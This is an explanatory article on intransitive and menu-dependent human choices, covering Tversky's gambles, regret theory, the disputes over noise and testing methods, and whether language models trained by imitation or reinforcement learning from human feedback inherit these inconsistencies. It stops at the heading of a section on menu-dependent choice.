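# Intransitive and menu-dependent human choices, and whether AI systems trained on them inherit the inconsistency

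## What intransitive and menu-dependent choices are, and how AI systems learn from choices

Most theories of choice in economics and psychology start by assuming that a person ranks the options and takes the highest. Real choices do not always fit a ranking. People sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which makes their choices intransitive. Their choices can also be menu-dependent, meaning that their choice between two options changes when a third is added. Developers train AI systems on what people write and choose, so the systems may pick up the same inconsistencies.

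Cyclic preferences are easiest to see in an example from Schumm (1987), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) retells. An agent chooses between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and the other balls seem equally good to her. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue. Each preference is reasonable on its own, but together they form a cycle. The cycle depends on her not noticing small differences. For example, the red ball in box 3 must seem to her just as good as the red balls in boxes 1 and 2, although she can tell those two apart.

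*Deviations of rational choice* describes an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which adding a third option shifted choices between the first two. One group chose between six dollars and a nice pen, and 64% took the money. A second group could also choose a plain, less attractive pen. Only 2% took it, but the share taking the nice pen rose from 36% to 46%, and the share taking the money fell to 52%. The plain pen acted as a decoy, drawing people to the option it resembled. It was worse than the nice pen in every respect but not clearly worse than the cash, which is a different sort of thing. Each person saw only one of the two sets of options, so the evidence is a difference between groups rather than individuals changing their minds.

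### Preferences and the utility scale

A preference is a person's comparative evaluation of options, such as Ann's preference for tea over coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from the impersonal claim that tea is better and from verdicts on a single item, such as "tea is good". Preferences are also distinct from choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not followed him. Experimenters can record choices, however, and any statement about a person's preferences is an inference from them. The menu is the set of options available when the person chooses.

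Transitivity is the requirement that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, then she prefers A to C. Without it, there is no single scale of value. A utility function gives each option a number, with the higher number going to whichever option the person prefers. For the ornament boxes, the numbers would have to satisfy u(1) > u(2) > u(3) > u(1), which is impossible because u(1) would have to be greater than itself.

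For a finite set of options, the converse also holds. Columbia University's lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* give the theorem: a relation on a finite set has a utility representation if and only if it is a complete preference relation, meaning that it is transitive and compares every pair. One proof scores each option by the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is also at least as good as every option counted in B's score, so A's score cannot be lower. If A is strictly better, A's score also counts A itself, which B's score does not, so A's score is higher. Only the order of the scores matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as scores of 300, 2 and 1.

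In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) define a rational decision-maker, human or artificial, as one for which a utility function exists. Others argue for transitivity on the grounds that a trader could in principle charge someone with cyclic preferences a small fee for every swap around the cycle.

### Choices that vary from one occasion to the next

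All of this assumes that a person will give the same answer each time they are asked, but people often don't, so researchers work with choice probabilities. P(A, B) is the probability of choosing A when the menu is A and B. With people, experimenters estimate it from repeated trials or from the share of a group who choose A. With a language model, they can often read it directly, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), including the tokens that stand for the two options.

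Transitivity then needs a version for probabilities, and the most familiar is weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(A, B) ≥ ½ and P(B, C) ≥ ½, then P(A, C) ≥ ½.

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Someone who chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, but A over C only 40% of the time, violates it. Song and colleagues note that the condition holds exactly when some utility function rates A at least as high as B if and only if P(A, B), the probability of choosing A over B, is at least one half.

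That person doesn't necessarily have cyclic preferences. Her choices may come from a mixture of orderings, meaning that she draws one of several rankings each time she chooses. Each ranking is transitive, so her preferences are transitive at every moment even though the ranking varies. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies this model to people's choices among five items, using up to fifteen choices for each of the ten pairs.

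Suppose she uses three rankings equally often: A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A ranks above B in two of the three, B above C in two, and C above A in two. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability two thirds. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although she never had an intransitive preference. The same arithmetic applies to three voters who each hold one of these rankings. Each voter is consistent, but majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle.

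Mixtures do have a limit, and it gives researchers something to test. Whenever a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C. So P(A, C) must be at least as large as the probability that both of the other comparisons hold at once, and that probability is at least P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1. Rearranged, this is the triangle inequality:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

For up to five options, choice probabilities fit some mixture of orderings if and only if every such inequality holds. In the example of three rankings, the left side is ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. A mixture can therefore fit an evenly balanced cycle of three options unless each link has a probability above ⅔.

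Choices can pass one test and fail the other. The three rankings satisfy the triangle inequality but fail weak stochastic transitivity. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 60% of the time satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 is 1.2, which is more than the 1 that the triangle inequality allows, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce her choices. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in their commentary *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, treat the two conditions as different ways of modelling a chooser who is transitive but variable, and they use both to reclassify the participants in an earlier experiment. The choice of condition can decide whether a given set of data counts as intransitive, and much of the argument over the gambles that Amos Tversky used to produce cycles is about which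 condition to use.

Economists usually express the same idea as a random utility model. On each occasion, a person chooses the option with the highest utility, and the utilities vary randomly between occasions with mood, attention or other factors. The utilities rank the options on any one occasion so, ties aside, the model is a mixture of orderings expressed in numbers.

### Comparing menus of different sizes

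Everything so far involves pairs. Decoys require a comparison between a smaller menu and a larger one, and two conditions say what ought to stay fixed between them. Write P(A | M) for the probability of choosing A from menu M, and let M′ be a larger menu that contains M. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, state both. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA, fixes the odds between any two options:

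P(A | M) / P(B | M) = P(A | M′) / P(B | M′).

Regularity asks for less. It requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one already there:

P(A | M′) ≤ P(A | M).

In an invented example, people split 50/50 between a target and its rival. When a decoy is added to the menu, 60% choose the target, 38% the rival and 2% the decoy. The odds of choosing the target over the rival rise from 1 to about 1.6, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The target's share also rises from 50% to 60%, which violates regularity.

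Any choice pattern that violates regularity also violates IIA. If IIA held, adding an option would multiply the shares of all the old options by the same factor. Those shares added up to 100% before and cannot add up to more than 100% now, so the factor cannot exceed one and no share can rise. But IIA can fail while regularity holds. Suppose half of a café's customers want coffee and half want tea, and the café adds a second tea almost identical to the first. Coffee keeps its 50% and the teas take 25% each. The odds of coffee to the original tea have doubled, which violates IIA, but no option's share has risen. Tversky documented this pattern in the 1970s as the similarity effect.

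A random utility model can explain the café customers' choices, but it can't explain the decoy shares if the distribution of utilities is the same for every menu. Whenever the target has the highest utility of the three options, it also has the highest utility of the two that remain when the decoy is removed. Customers must therefore choose the target from the pair at least as often as from the full menu. So ordinary variation in taste can produce violations of IIA, whereas a violation of regularity rules out every random utility model in which tastes don't depend on the menu.

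Cycles and menu dependence are thus different failures that take different data to detect. Choices between pairs can reveal a cycle but not a decoy effect. Suppose that in pairs people split evenly between target and rival, choose the target over the decoy 98% of the time, and choose the rival over the decoy 80% of the time. These figures satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and every triangle inequality. Someone who tested only pairs would call these people consistent and would not expect the 60/38/2 split when all three options are offered.

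A strict cycle in pairwise choices leads to menu dependence when all the options are offered together. Whichever of the three boxes the ornament buyer takes, she would have chosen one of the others over it in a pair, so her choice between those two depends on whether the third is available. A decoy effect, however, doesn't imply that pairwise choices form a cycle.

### How AI systems learn from people

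A language model first learns by imitation. Developers train it to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and it succeeds when it matches what people wrote. The result is called a base model. Developers commonly then fine-tune it to imitate demonstrations, a smaller and better set of examples that show good responses to requests. Neither kind of training requires the choices in the text to be consistent with each other.

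The other route is to learn from comparisons. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Nathan Lambert says this is practical because judging is much easier than writing, so someone who could not write a good answer can often still pick the better of two. Comparisons also help when there may be no correct answer to copy. Developers can reward the right answer to a mathematics problem, but with Lambert's example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, they have to ask someone which is better.

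*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. After fine-tuning a language model on demonstrations, developers collect human judgements between pairs of responses and use them to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. The reward model is usually based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Because numerical scores have a transitive order, the method assumes that preferences do too. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the comparisons without a separate reward model but keep the Bradley-Terry assumption.

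These two routes treat an inconsistent person differently. Imitation trains a system to reproduce the person's choices, including any that form a circle. Reward modeling fits the single scale that best accounts for those choices, even when no scale accounts for all of them. Lambert argues that a single score represents preferences poorly because they depend on context and framing, can be intransitive when the options are complex, and have many dimensions.

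Most deployed systems have been through both kinds of training, and the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model means that the final system still depends on what it learned by imitation. In the ideal solution that Raheja and Pochhi give, the probability of a response is proportional to its probability under the fine-tuned model multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. When two responses have the same score, the odds between them are the same as they were after imitation training, so a consistent reward model does not guarantee a consistent system.

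According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairwise judgements, though makers of image models commonly ask users to pick one image from several. Pairwise data can contain cycles but, for the reason given above, cannot show a decoy effect. Ordinary text describes people choosing from menus of many sizes.

### What counts as inheritance

An AI system inherits an inconsistency when it behaves inconsistently because the same inconsistency was in the human data it learned from. This cause is difficult to establish, since AI systems can also be inconsistent for many reasons unrelated to human preferences.

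A system that always picks the first option can produce a cycle of choices without having any preferences about the options. Asked to choose between A and B, then B and C, then C and A, it will pick A, then B, then C. This is a real risk, since Song and colleagues found that option order affected the language models they tested. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They also found that a model's choices were transitive more or less often depending on whether the same probability was written as a fraction or a percentage.

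An AI system's inconsistency is better evidence of inheritance when it resembles people's. A cycle of three options can run in either of two directions, and in some experiments human cycles tend to run in one of them. Song and colleagues call cycles in that direction "human-aligned" and those in the opposite direction "non-human". Non-human cycles are unlikely to be inherited. Human-aligned cycles may be, but a system might also independently arrive at the same shortcut people use, for instance by ignoring differences between nearly equal numbers. Language models also learn from published accounts of the decoy effect, so a model may reproduce the effect from those descriptions rather than from people's actual choices.

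The most direct test of whether a model inherits inconsistency from its training data would be to change the data and see whether the inconsistency changes too. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version is a weaker test. It can show at which stage of training an inconsistency appeared or faded, but each stage changes many things at once.

An AI system could also inherit intransitive choices from a group whose members each choose consistently. Training data pool the choices of many people, and three consistent voters are enough to produce a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A system that faithfully imitated the pooled choices could reproduce such a cycle. It would have inherited the cycle from the data, but this would not be evidence that it had copied a flaw in anyone's reasoning.

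## Experiments on intransitive choice, and the dispute over noise

By the late 1960s, researchers had tested transitivity in at least seven experiments on preference without finding a significant violation. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) asked whether and under what conditions he could produce reliable cycles, rather than whether human preferences are transitive in general. He started from a decision rule that produces cycles when the options are spaced in a certain way, designed options to suit the rule, and selected people who seemed to use it.

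### Tversky's threshold rule and gambles

The rule applies to options that differ in two respects, one more important than the other. In Tversky's example, an employer cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by three points or less, she treats them as equally intelligent and chooses the more experienced one. Otherwise, she chooses the one with the higher score. Decision theorists call this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because she considers the attributes in order of importance, just as we alphabetise words by their first letter before their second, and a semiorder because she treats small differences as no difference.

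Suppose she compares these three applicants, whose scores follow the pattern of a small matrix in Tversky's paper:

| Applicant | Intelligence score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

X and Y are three points apart, so she ignores the scores and takes X for the extra experience. Y and Z are also three points apart, so she takes Y. But X and Z are six points apart, which is too much to ignore, so she takes Z. She has chosen X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The cycle arises because she ignores each three-point difference but not the six-point difference they add up to.

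For his first experiment, Tversky built five gambles with the same structure. Each paid a prize with some probability and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc with a spinner. This made a 1/24 difference in chance hard to see, while a 25-cent difference in prize was easy to read. He expected some people to choose by prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and by chance of winning when comparing gambles far apart. Anyone who did so would have to violate transitivity somewhere between a and e.

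Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session, where they chose three times between the gambles in each neighbouring pair and three times between a and e. He kept the eight who preferred the larger prize in most of the neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. These eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose 20 times between each pair of gambles. He mixed in choices between other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers.

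Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction. One chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Another described the threshold rule almost exactly when Tversky interviewed him afterwards. Asked whether the rule might lead to intransitive choices, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

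The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave three sets of gambles to 36 other undergraduates, whom he had not screened. With the original set, 13 met the criterion he had used to pick the original eight subjects. Only six met it when he widened the gaps in probability, and eight when he narrowed the gaps in prize.

The second experiment replaced gambles with college applicants. Another 36 undergraduates saw percentile ranks for each applicant's intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most but that the ranks might not be perfectly reliable, which came close to telling them to use the threshold rule. Fifteen students passed the screening. He used their first answers to estimate how large a gap in intellectual ability each would ignore, then designed new applicants around that threshold. When the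 students judged these applicants about two weeks later, 30.7% of the triples were intransitive. The best-fitting transitive pattern predicted 19.9%, and the threshold rule predicted 30.2%. One student, when shown his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake somewhere.

People do not have to ignore anything to produce a cycle. Tversky also described an additive-difference model, in which a chooser compares two options one attribute at a time, weighs each difference, and adds up the results. She chooses x over y when

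φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0,

where u₁(x) is the value to her of x's first attribute and φ₁ is the function that turns a difference on that attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. If every φ is a straight line, this amounts to scoring each option separately and comparing totals, so her choices are transitive. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes this is the only transitive case. With two attributes, the two functions must be identical apart from a change of unit. The threshold rule is an extreme case, in which φ stays at zero until the difference is large enough.

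### Regret and probable winners

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden introduced in 1982, leads to cycles in the same way. A person choosing between two gambles imagines how each might turn out and how much she would regret having missed the better result. If large regrets weigh more than in proportion to their size, she can go round in a circle. In this invented example, someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, blue or green:

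| Ticket | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30 | £20 | £10 |
| B | £10 | £30 | £20 |
| C | £20 | £10 | £30 |

Ticket A pays £20 more than ticket B if the ball drawn is red, and £10 less if it is blue or green. Someone who minds missing £20 more than twice as much as missing £10 will choose A. For the same reason, they will choose B over C, because B pays £20 more on blue, and C over A, because C pays £20 more on green. These choices form a cycle, even though all three tickets offer the same prizes with the same chances.

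Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden looked for cycles of this kind in experiments published in 1989 and 1991. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) reports that these three and other researchers found the cycles that regret theory predicts more often than cycles in the opposite direction. They took the imbalance as evidence of real intransitivity, because they expected careless mistakes to produce both kinds of cycle equally often.

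Someone who only wanted the ticket most likely to pay more would go round the same three tickets the other way. B beats A on two colours out of three, C beats B on two, and A beats C on two. In 1959 the mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła showed that the same thing can happen when the gambles are independent, with a separate draw for each. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, used this paradox to design lotteries. In the set that produced the most cycles, each lottery had three equally likely prizes:

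- X paid £15, £15 or £3.
- Y paid £10 whatever happened.
- Z paid £27, £5 or £5.

X pays more than Y whenever X pays £15, which has probability 2/3. Y pays more than Z whenever Z pays £5, which also has probability 2/3. Z pays more than X if Z pays £27, which has probability 1/3, or if Z pays £5 and X pays £3, which has probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, for a total of 5/9. So X probably beats Y, Y probably beats Z, and Z probably beats X. This matters to anyone whose reward depends on coming out ahead, such as a broker whose manager pays a bonus for the best-performing portfolio.

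Butler and Pogrebna gave 11 sets of three lotteries to 100 students at the University of Warwick. The students chose between the lotteries in each pair twice, with other tasks in between, and were paid according to one of their answers. In ten of the sets, 26.5% of the triples of choices were cycles, compared with 6% in the control set, which resembled the lotteries of earlier experiments. With X, Y and Z, 59 students cycled the first time and 60 the second. Thirty-four cycled both times, 26 of them in the same direction.

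However, most of these people cycled in the opposite direction, choosing the probable loser in each pair. They took the sure £10 over X, Z over the sure £10, and X over Z. Across the ten sets, cycles in this direction outnumbered cycles toward the probable winner by 19 to 7. Butler and Pogrebna had used the paradox to find lotteries on which people cycle, but a preference for the probable winner cannot explain why most of them did.

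### Noise and changing tastes

This evidence is not decisive if people with transitive preferences can produce the same data. They might have a fixed ranking and sometimes choose against it by mistake, or their ranking might change between choices.

Random mistakes can produce one cycle more often than the other, even when a person's preferences are transitive. The argument from regret cycles had assumed that they would produce both equally often. Suppose someone ranks A above B and B above C, and makes a mistake on each pair 20% of the time. Choosing A over B, B over C and C over A takes one mistake, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. The opposite cycle takes two mistakes, with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, so it is a quarter as common. Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti made this objection in 1993, after repeating the regret experiments and fitting a model with transitive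 preferences and random errors. But they needed some error rates above 25% to fit the data, which is high for simple choices.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, emphasised that a person's ranking of the options can change between choices. Their example is an adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the meeting place nearest to her classroom. Across the three days, she chooses place A over B, B over C, and C over A with a probability of two thirds each, as in the mixture of three rankings described earlier. These choices form a cycle, but her ranking on any given day is transitive because she orders the places by distance. Tversky treated the option a person chose most often as the preferred one, so he could have mistaken a chooser like this for an intransitive one.

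A mixture of orderings such as the adviser's must still satisfy the triangle inequality, P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1, so Regenwetter and colleagues used this inequality as their test. The observed choice rates of Tversky's participant with the 15% figure violate it. He chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and a over e 15%, so the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. In all, his choices violated six of the 20 triangle inequalities that apply to five options.

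But each of these percentages comes from only 20 choices. Someone whose true probabilities lie exactly on the limit will often produce percentages slightly beyond it by chance, so a statistical test is needed to judge whether a violation is too large to be chance. Tversky had tested weak stochastic transitivity with the standard likelihood-ratio test, which gives the wrong answer near such a limit. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne pointed this out in 1985. Using the correct distribution, they found that only one of Tversky's violations was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

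Regenwetter and colleagues applied a corrected test of the triangle inequality to Tversky's data and found that six of his eight participants fell outside the limits, but only one did so significantly. The p-value for the man who broke six inequalities was 0.34, so a transitive chooser with changing tastes could easily have produced choices at least as far outside the limits. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening anyone. Each student made 818 choices among updated versions of Tversky's gambles, a second set with equal expected values, and a third set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only one student violated the triangle inequality significantly on the cash gambles, doing so on both sets, and no one did on the third set.

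The result reflects more than a failure to detect violations. In simulations with the same number of choices, Regenwetter and colleagues drew the true probabilities at random from outside the limits, and the test detected the violation 76.6% of the time. In addition, 23 of the 54 sets of choices satisfied every inequality exactly, while none of 1,000 randomly drawn sets did. The sample was also unscreened, so the main reason to discount Tversky's result as a guide to how common cycles are does not apply here.

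Choices between Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries are harder to explain by changing tastes. If each choice draws a new ranking from an equal mixture of three rankings, a cycle in a given direction appears 8 times in 27, or about 30% of the time. All 59 first-round cycles among X, Y and Z ran in the same direction. The students' choices when all three lotteries were on offer don't fit a mixture either. Students chose Y over Z 35.5% of the time but put Y first among the three 48.5% of the time. This violates regularity, which every mixture of orderings must satisfy, so these lotteries produced menu dependence as well as cycles.

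Butler and Pogrebna found that the 51 students who gave the most consistent answers between rounds averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, while the other 49 averaged 4.6. If mistakes caused the cycles, the students who made the most mistakes should have cycled the most.

### Whether people repeat their cycles

As Michael Birnbaum has long argued, the triangle inequality is a reliable test of transitivity only if people always choose what they prefer at that moment. His *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021) gives the example of someone with a fixed ranking of X above Y above Z, who errs 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% of the time on X against Z. She chooses X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% and X over Z 70%. That gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 1 even though her preferences are transitive.

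Choice percentages for separate pairs can also look transitive when the underlying preferences are often cyclic. Suppose a person prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X a third of the time, has the opposite cycle another third, and ranks X above Y above Z the rest of the time. The two cycles cancel out in the percentages, so her choices satisfy both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, even though her preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time. A good fit to a mixture of rankings therefore does not prove that a person's preferences are never cyclic.

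Birnbaum instead looks at whole patterns of choices and checks which ones people repeat. In a true-and-error model, each person has a true preference on every pair that stays fixed throughout a short session, and makes a mistake on each choice with probability e. The experimenter shows the same pair twice in the session. A person gives different answers if she makes a mistake exactly one of the two times, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If 32% of people change their answer, e is 0.2, because 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

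Once the error rate is known, the experimenter can work out how many people really prefer A. Call that share p. The people who choose A both times are those who prefer it and made no mistakes, plus those who prefer B and made two:

P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e².

If p is the share of people who truly prefer A and the error rate is 0.2, the share who choose A twice is 0.64p + 0.04(1 − p). If that share is 34%, half of all people prefer A. If it is 4%, nobody does, and everyone who chose A twice made a mistake both times. The same method works for three pairs, which have eight possible patterns of answers, two of them cycles. The model estimates the share of people who truly have each pattern, without assuming that the cycles are mistakes.

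Birnbaum and Gutierrez applied this to two versions of Tversky's gambles. The first had 417 participants, and the second, with prizes 100 times as large, had 327 from the same pool of students. On gambles a, c and e, five of the 417 gave the cycle that Tversky's rule predicts on both occasions, and five gave the opposite cycle both times. In the second version, one person repeated the predicted cycle and one repeated the opposite cycle. They estimated that about 5% of people in the first version and 1% in the second were truly intransitive. The low count is informative because, at the error rates estimated for the first version (13%, 8% and 6% on the three pairs), a truly cyclic person would repeat the full cycle more than half the time. By far the most common pattern was to prefer the gamble with the better chance of winning, which 220 of the 417 did on both occasions.

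The display could explain part of the gap between these results and Tversky's. Birnbaum and Gutierrez wrote the probabilities as numbers, which makes small differences harder to overlook. They ran a second experiment with pie charts, and cycles were slightly more common when the charts had no numbers, but few people were intransitive. The display doesn't fully explain why 13 of Tversky's 36 unscreened students met his screening criterion while fewer than 10% of Birnbaum and Gutierrez's met a similar one.

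Butler and Pogrebna's students did repeat their cycles. In the ten sets, students gave the same three answers in both rounds in 366 of 1,000 cases, and 117 of those repeated patterns (32%) were cycles. The corresponding figure in the first version of Birnbaum and Gutierrez's experiment was 4%. Birnbaum reanalysed Butler and Pogrebna's data with his own method and estimated that about 11% of the preference patterns were cycles in the direction of the probable winner and about 18% in the other direction. The evidence was statistically significant for four of the 11 sets.

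Birnbaum, the leading critic of the earlier evidence for cycles, ran a new experiment to find out whether a few people cycle all the time or many people cycle now and then. He used lotteries of a kind that Butler and Pogrebna had designed to produce cycles. Each of 22 people answered every question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and the data of most of the others were consistent with transitivity. Fourteen showed evidence that their true preferences had changed over the sessions.

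### The test from response times

Another reply is to show that intransitive models fit the data better. In 2020, Rob Ranyard and colleagues fitted additive-difference models to people's choices and compared them with rival models. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, object that such a comparison can only identify the best of the models tested, and that someone can always propose another transitive model with a different kind of noise. To rule out all such transitive models together, they used the time people take to choose.

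It relies on an old finding from psychology that people decide faster when the decision is easy. If someone strongly prefers x to y, she chooses x quickly and rarely makes a mistake. If she is nearly indifferent, she chooses slowly and often against her preference. Mistakes should therefore tend to be slow.

To apply the test to a pair, the researcher sets a deadline, say one second, and counts how often the person chose x within it and how often she chose y. Then the researcher repeats the count for every other possible deadline. If x is never behind, the test concludes that she prefers x. In symbols, the condition is

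P(x, y) × F(t) ≥ (1 − P(x, y)) × G(t) at every deadline t,

where F(t) is the share of her choices of x that took no longer than t, and G(t) is the same share for her choices of y. A majority is necessary, because with a long enough deadline the counts include every choice, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose that a person chooses x 60 times out of 100, but that seven of her ten fastest choices are for y. Then y is ahead at an early deadline, and the test gives no verdict on the pair.

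The condition works because of what the model assumes about a single choice. On each occasion the person has a momentary strength of preference, V, which is her underlying preference plus noise that averages zero. She chooses x if V is positive and y if it is negative, and the further V is from zero, the faster she chooses. Choices made before a given deadline are therefore the ones in which V was further from zero than some size s. If x leads at every deadline, then P(V > s) is at least as large as P(V < −s) for every s. The average of V is the sum of these leads over all sizes:

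average of V = ∫₀^∞ [P(V > s) − P(V < −s)] ds.

If none of the leads is negative, neither is the average. Since the noise averages zero, the average of V is the underlying preference. This holds even if the noise is asymmetric or differs from one pair to another.

If x beats y, y beats z and z beats x by this test, the result rules out every transitive model of this type, including those with changing tastes. In these models each option has a utility, which may vary, and the average strength for each pair is the difference between the two options' average utilities. Those differences add up to zero around a cycle, so they cannot all be positive.

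Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to data from two existing experiments on gambles. In the first, by Clintin Davis-Stober and colleagues, each of 60 people faced each pair of gambles 48 times. In the second, by Tobias Kalenscher and colleagues, each of 30 people faced each pair 20 times while in a brain scanner. The test could classify a cycle of options only when it gave a result for every pair in it, which happened for 20.82% of the possible cycles in the first dataset and 54.25% in the second. Of the cycles it could classify, an average of 19.24% were intransitive in the first dataset and 13.83% in the second, or very roughly 4% and 7% of all possible cycles. Individuals varied a great deal. In the second dataset, some people had no intransitive cycles, while for others half of the classifiable cycles were intransitive.

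Alós-Ferrer and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence that intransitive preferences exist. Their argument is strong against the claim that some form of noise in the chooser could always explain the data, but it is open to two objections. First, it assumes that a person takes equally long to choose x or y when her momentary preference for each is equally strong. If a large prize caught her eye and she chose it quickly whether or not she strongly preferred it, the test could attribute to her a preference she doesn't have. Second, the proof assumes that the true choice probabilities and response-time distributions are known, but the researchers had to estimate them from a limited number of choices, so their result is subject to sampling error.

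One of their examples shows how much this could matter. Participant 27 in the brain-scanner study chose the first gamble over the second 65% of the time, the second over the third 90%, and the third over the first 60%. All three pairs passed the test, so the cycle counts as intransitive. But 60% is only 12 of 20 choices, and a person with no preference between the third and first gambles would choose the third at least that often about a quarter of the time. Brown and colleagues had analysed the same dataset from the choices alone, allowing for sampling error. They classified 14 of the 30 people as transitive and seven under models that allow cycles, and found too little evidence to classify the other nine. If the two papers number the participants in the same way, Brown and colleagues classified participant 27 as transitive.

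Surprisingly, Participant 27's choices cycled in the opposite direction from those of Tversky's participants. Tversky's participants favored the larger prize when two gambles were close together and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. Participant 27 gave up a little money for a slightly better chance when the gambles were close together, but took the larger prize when they were far apart. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe this pattern as typical of the intransitive cycles they found. Given this result and Butler and Pogrebna's reverse cycles, it is risky to say that human cycles run in a single direction without naming the gambles and the experiment. An AI system whose cycles match Tversky's would match only some of the human evidence.

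### From gambles to ordinary choices

Nearly all of these experiments used small gambles, with prizes and probabilities chosen to make the options hard to compare. There is less evidence on other kinds of choice, and it leans towards transitivity. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, asked people to choose between states of health, allowed for errors in their choices, and found no substantial or systematic cycles.

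In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter and colleagues tested 28 people for intransitive moral choices, using methods like those they had used on gambles. Every person's choices were consistent with a single transitive ranking plus noise. They were also consistent with a random utility model, in which a person is uncertain or changeable about what is right but has a transitive ranking on each occasion. The single-ranking model fitted badly when it allowed only a low rate of error, and after comparing the models the researchers favoured random utility. Cycles might have seemed more likely here than in gambles, since people often hold several values with no agreed way to trade one off against another. Twenty-eight people are too few to rule out cycles in a small minority. If the result holds more widely, though, most of the inconsistency in one person's moral choices comes from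 changes in their ranking between occasions, rather than from a ranking that is itself cyclic.

Any large set of comparisons will contain some cycles. In *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, 252 people compared their own motives in pairs, and 8% of the triples were cycles. When people ordered ages, heights and weights, which have a transitive order, 2.6% of the triples were cycles. A count of cycles is therefore evidence about preferences only when compared with a baseline like this.

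Asking the same question many times is the best way to improve on such counts, because researchers can then estimate how often a person errs. But it also makes the choices less like those of ordinary life. Someone who makes 818 choices between similar gambles may settle into a rule that she would never use for a single decision, and over 30 sessions she may change her mind, as most of Birnbaum's participants seem to have done. Most of these experiments also made people pick one option even when they had no preference. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that this can make preferences look cyclic, because an indifferent person will choose each option about half the time, and small samples of such choices often form cycles by chance.

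Outside the laboratory, people usually choose between a given pair of options only once, and nobody records how long they took. The comparisons that developers pool from many people to train AI systems often lack repeated choices and response times too. A cycle in such data could come from a mistake, a change of mind, a disagreement between people or a cyclic preference, and these are hard to distinguish without repeated answers from the same person.

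## Experiments on menu-dependent choice

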